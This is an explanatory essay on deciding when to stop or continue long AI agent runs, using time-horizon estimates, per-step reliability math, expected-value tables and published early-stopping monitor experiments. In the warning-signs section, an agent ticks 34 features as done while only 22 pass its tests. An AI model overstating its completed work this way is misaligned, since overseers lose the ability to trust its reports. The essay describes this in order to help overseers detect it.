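A controller that stops runs also loses some of the data needed to test it. If it stops every run that scores below 0.2, nobody learns how many of those runs would have succeeded. One remedy is to let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue. If 30 of 100 such runs succeed, the controller has been stopping far too many good runs.

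### Starting from a base rate

Without a record of similar runs, an overseer can start from how often agents complete tasks of a given length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks and had each model attempt every task about eight times. They then fitted the formula

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

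where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. Tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 36% chance and one five times as long has a 20% chance.

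METR, the group behind this measure, published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 2025 slope still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon has an 80% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 200-hour task.

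These figures are much less certain than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks. With the slope above, the model's chance of completing a 20-hour task could be as low as 24% or as high as 74%. The slope also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range.

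The result also depends on whose completion time the overseer uses. On some of METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. If a programmer who knows the billing service would need 10 hours, the formula gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 77% chance of success. A contractor might need 50 to 180 hours for the same work, which lowers the chance to between 45% and 21%.

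METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so they have the same problem as a record without abandoned runs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues found lower success on messier tasks of the same length. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The formula may therefore predict fairly well whether the billing service will pass its tests, but poorly whether the company's programmers will want to maintain it.

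A base rate from task length applies to a run that is just starting. For a run at step 600, a better starting point is the 50% success rate of the 40 past billing runs that were still going at that step. The overseer can refine this estimate with a sign that distinguishes the runs that succeeded from those that failed. Suppose the rate of verified progress had at least halved in 20 of the 40 runs, and only three of those 20 succeeded.

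| Rate of verified progress | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least halved | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| Held up better | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The current run gained 4.5 working features per 100 steps up to step 400 and 2 per 100 steps since, so it belongs in the first row. Its estimated chance falls from 50% to 15%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the overseer tried many signs before choosing this one, the true difference is probably smaller, and the overseer can measure how much smaller only with new runs.

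The chance of success after the same sign appears depends on how often the agent normally succeeds from that point. The sign is 17/3, or about 5.7, times as frequent among failures as among successes, so it divides the odds of success by 5.7. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, its chance of success falls to 15%. If it normally succeeds 80% of the time, the odds fall from 4 to about 0.7, which is a 41% chance.

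### Multiplying the reliability of steps

A more pessimistic base rate comes from multiplying the chances of getting each step right. If an agent does each step correctly with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a chosen chance of success $s$:

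$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task if each step is 99% reliable, and a 693-step task if each step is 99.9% reliable. An improvement that looks small on a single-step test therefore makes feasible tasks ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes every step has the same independent chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake. For the billing service, at 99% reliability per step, the formula gives a less than 0.1% chance of getting through 764 more steps. That is far too low, since half of the past runs that reached step 600 succeeded.

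Recovery explains much of the gap. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs half of them, the chance is 61%. Repairs take extra steps, so recovery can make a run longer as well as more likely to succeed.

Multiplying an agent's average per-step reliability understates its success rate when mistakes cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 99%, and multiplying that over 100 steps predicts success in 37% of tasks. The agent would actually complete 100 steps in 57% of tasks, which includes all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones.

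Reliability can also fall during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total, one word at a time. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but after 15 words it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers edited the models' histories to contain no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, and it fell further as they inserted more mistakes.

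If per-step reliability falls steadily from 99% to 97% over 100 steps, the chance of success drops to 13%. The effect of past mistakes on later steps matters mainly for agents that can recover, because in the simple formula the first mistake ends the task. In those agents, a run of mistakes can also make repairs less reliable. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps of the addition task in one turn. An overseer should therefore measure how often an agent recovers instead of assuming that it can't.

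### When another step is worth paying for

Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success times the value of the result exceeds the remaining cost:

$$P(\text{success}) \times V > C_{\text{remaining}}$$

Suppose the finished billing service is worth $2,000, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and each step costs $0.50. Assume for now that the overseer can extend the 1,000-step budget.

| Evidence | Chance | Steps left | Expected value | Remaining cost | Difference |
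|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 past runs, average pace | 50% | 764 | $1,000 | $382 | +$618 |
| The 20 that had slowed down, recent pace | 15% | 1,400 | $300 | $700 | −$400 |

The first line favors finishing the job, but the second, which favors stopping, uses more of what the overseer knows about this run, including the sharp drop in its pace. At 1,400 steps, finishing would need a 35% chance of success to break even.

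The $300 already spent appears in neither line because the company can't get it back whether it continues or stops. An overseer who argues that stopping would waste the first 600 steps is counting money that is already gone. Those steps matter to the decision only for what they produced, such as 22 working features that a new run would otherwise have to build.

The chance of success and the cost must also describe the same plan. Past runs had to finish by step 1,000, so the 15% is the chance of success within another 400 steps, which cost at most $200. The −$400 applies to continuing until the task is finished, however long that takes, and a longer run might succeed more than 15% of the time. With a 15% chance and a $200 cost, continuing to step 1,000 and stopping there even if the task is unfinished would be worth about $100. But this run would have to finish 28 features in those 400 steps,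 at three and a half times its recent pace. If that lowers its chance of success below 10%, the shorter plan loses money too.

### Experiments on stopping early

Several experiments since 2025 have measured what happens when a controller stops runs that seem likely to fail. The researchers mostly replayed complete runs, so they knew which of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

| Experiment | What triggers a stop | Compute saved | Successes lost |
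|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The model declares the task impossible | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | 1.6–4.2 points off the success rate |
| Wang and colleagues | FailFast's score | 15–20% of all tokens | About 5% of successful runs |
| Ruan and colleagues | A probe of the model's activations | 14–45% of all tokens | About 5% of successful runs |

The savings in the first row look large partly because they exclude the tokens in successful runs. The other two rows each show results at one setting, and a looser setting saves more. Ruan and colleagues saved 25% to 60% of tokens when they accepted losing about 10% of successes. At FailFast's 5% setting with Qwen3.6-27B, 24% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded, and at its 25% setting this rose to 41%.

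Liang and colleagues work out when such stopping pays for itself. Let $g$ be the fraction of running costs saved, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a fraction of the same total, and $r$ the fraction of successes lost. The cost per success changes by the factor

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

so it falls only if $g > m + r$. Their monitor, StopLoss, reads the last three steps at regular intervals. On 425 software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the runs cost $28.44 in total and StopLoss cost $0.44. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor cost $33.20, more than the work it was supposed to save.

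A lower cost per success is the right goal for someone with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks. When each result has its own value, a lost success can be worth far more than the compute spent on it. If $K$ is the average cost of a success without stopping, and $V$ is its value, stopping is worthwhile only if $g - m > rV/K$. The last column of the table shows this condition applied to the published results.

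| Repairs and agent | Change in cost per success | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Stopping pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.5 times its cost |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 27.8% | 43.5% | 1.6 times its cost |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 8.4% | 19.8% | 4.3 times its cost |

The stopping rule in the second row cuts the cost per success by a quarter but gives up 40 of 144 successes. In the billing record, 72 of 100 runs succeeded and each run cost at most $500, so a success cost at most $694. A $2,000 service is worth at least about 2.9 times that, so a stopping rule with the second row's results would lose more money from missed successes than it saved.

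Both GPT-5.6 Luna rows use the same threshold, which Liang and colleagues had set on other tasks so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped far fewer than that on one benchmark and far more on the other, although its AUROC was almost the same on both. Successful runs on Pro were a little longer (a median of 16 steps instead of 13), which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake. The billing run is dozens of times longer, so an overseer can't use a threshold from these experiments.

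Stopping a run by mistake does less harm when only the best result matters, because little is lost if that run would have come second. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for better ways to train language models. Every 15 minutes, a controller judges whether the current training run is likely to beat the best finished one. It stopped 62.1% of runs early and reduced the use of computing hardware by an estimated 40% to 60%.

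The code changes from a stopped run may also be useful. When FailFast raised an alarm, Wang and colleagues had the same model make a new attempt, without the old conversation but with the option to inspect and apply the old code changes. At the 25% setting, this raised the share of repairs that Qwen3.6-27B completed from 66.6% to 71.8% and increased token use by 43.8%. Restarting without the old changes increased token use by 18.2% but raised the share to only 66.8%, mainly because it spoiled more of the runs that had been going well. For the billing service, a new session could start from the existing code and the list of failing tests, without the 600 steps of history.

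### When to check again

Adding a check that can end a run can increase the risk of stopping one that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, between 96% and 98% survive both, depending on whether the checks wrongly stop the same runs. With four such checks, as few as 92% might survive. Frequent checks therefore need stricter thresholds for stopping a run. FailFast also skips the early steps and requires several warnings before it stops a run.

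The number of past successes limits what an overseer can claim about a stopping rule. Even if the rule stops none of $n$ successful test runs, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence only that it lets at least a fraction $0.05^{1/n}$ of such runs finish. Ruan and colleagues calculate that claiming 98% requires 149 successes and claiming 99% requires 299. With the 20 late successes in the billing record, the overseer can claim at most 86%.

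A check is most useful just before a large expense, when its result could change the decision. In the billing example, the agent could spend 100 steps, or $50, on the shared tax code, and the engineer could then rerun the tests. The overseer could choose this trial instead of committing to 1,400 more steps or stopping now. Suppose 30 of the 50 features then pass. At the new pace of eight features per 100 steps, the other 20 would take 250 steps and cost $125. If the chance of success is back to 50%, continuing is worth $875. The trial is therefore worth its $50 cost if the chance of such a recovery is above about 6%.

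The overseer should set the condition for continuing before the trial starts. If 26 features pass at step 700, the remaining 24 would take 600 steps at the new pace and cost $300, which equals the value of a 15% chance of success. A reasonable rule is to stop unless more than 26 pass. Without a rule, the overseer could easily treat 24 passing features as a promising start.

### Warning signs

In a healthy run, the estimate of remaining steps falls by about one for every step the agent takes. In the billing run, the estimate rose, even if the overseer uses the full list of 50 features throughout. It was 711 steps at step 400, with 18 features working, and 764 at step 600, with 22 working. The expected finish moved from step 1,111 to step 1,364, a delay of 253 steps over a period in which the agent took 200.

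A widening gap between claimed and verified work is another warning sign. The agent has ticked 34 features and 22 of them pass, a gap of 12. If it has ticked 40 by the next check and 23 pass, the gap will have grown to 17 and most of the new ticks will be wrong. A steady gap is less worrying, since the agent may have finished features that haven't been tested yet. The overseer should also watch for features that used to pass and now fail, and for a feature list that grows faster than the agent completes it. Between steps 400 and 600, the number of working features rose by four while the list grew by ten.

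These signs need the same testing on past runs as any other estimator, because a sign that appears just as often in successful runs doesn't help predict failure. If the agent gives no warning, that is only weak evidence that the run is going well, because the models in BAGEN recognized their failures late.

### When to call in a person

A person's time is expensive compared with a few agent steps, so it should be used where it can change a costly decision. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with expensive model judges. Claude Opus 5 had the best AUROC in their study, 0.747, when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but its fees raised the cost per success by 34.7%. On the more expensive Pro repairs, the same judge lowered the cost per success by 26.5%. Human review would not be justified for the GPT-5.6 Luna repairs on Verified, which cost about seven cents each,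 but an hour of an engineer's time may be cheap compared with a billing service worth $2,000.

The overseer should call in a person when the agent needs a permission or decision it can't supply itself, since more steps won't help. A person should also approve any irreversible action, such as sending corrected invoices to customers, whatever the estimated chance of success. When the agent's assessment of a feature conflicts with the test results, an engineer can check whether the code or the test is wrong.

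The most useful thing an engineer could find out about the billing run is whether the 12 failing features share a cause. If one repair fixed ten of them, the service would have 32 working features. If there are 12 separate faults, the recent pace is probably a fair guide to future progress, and the overseer should stop the run.
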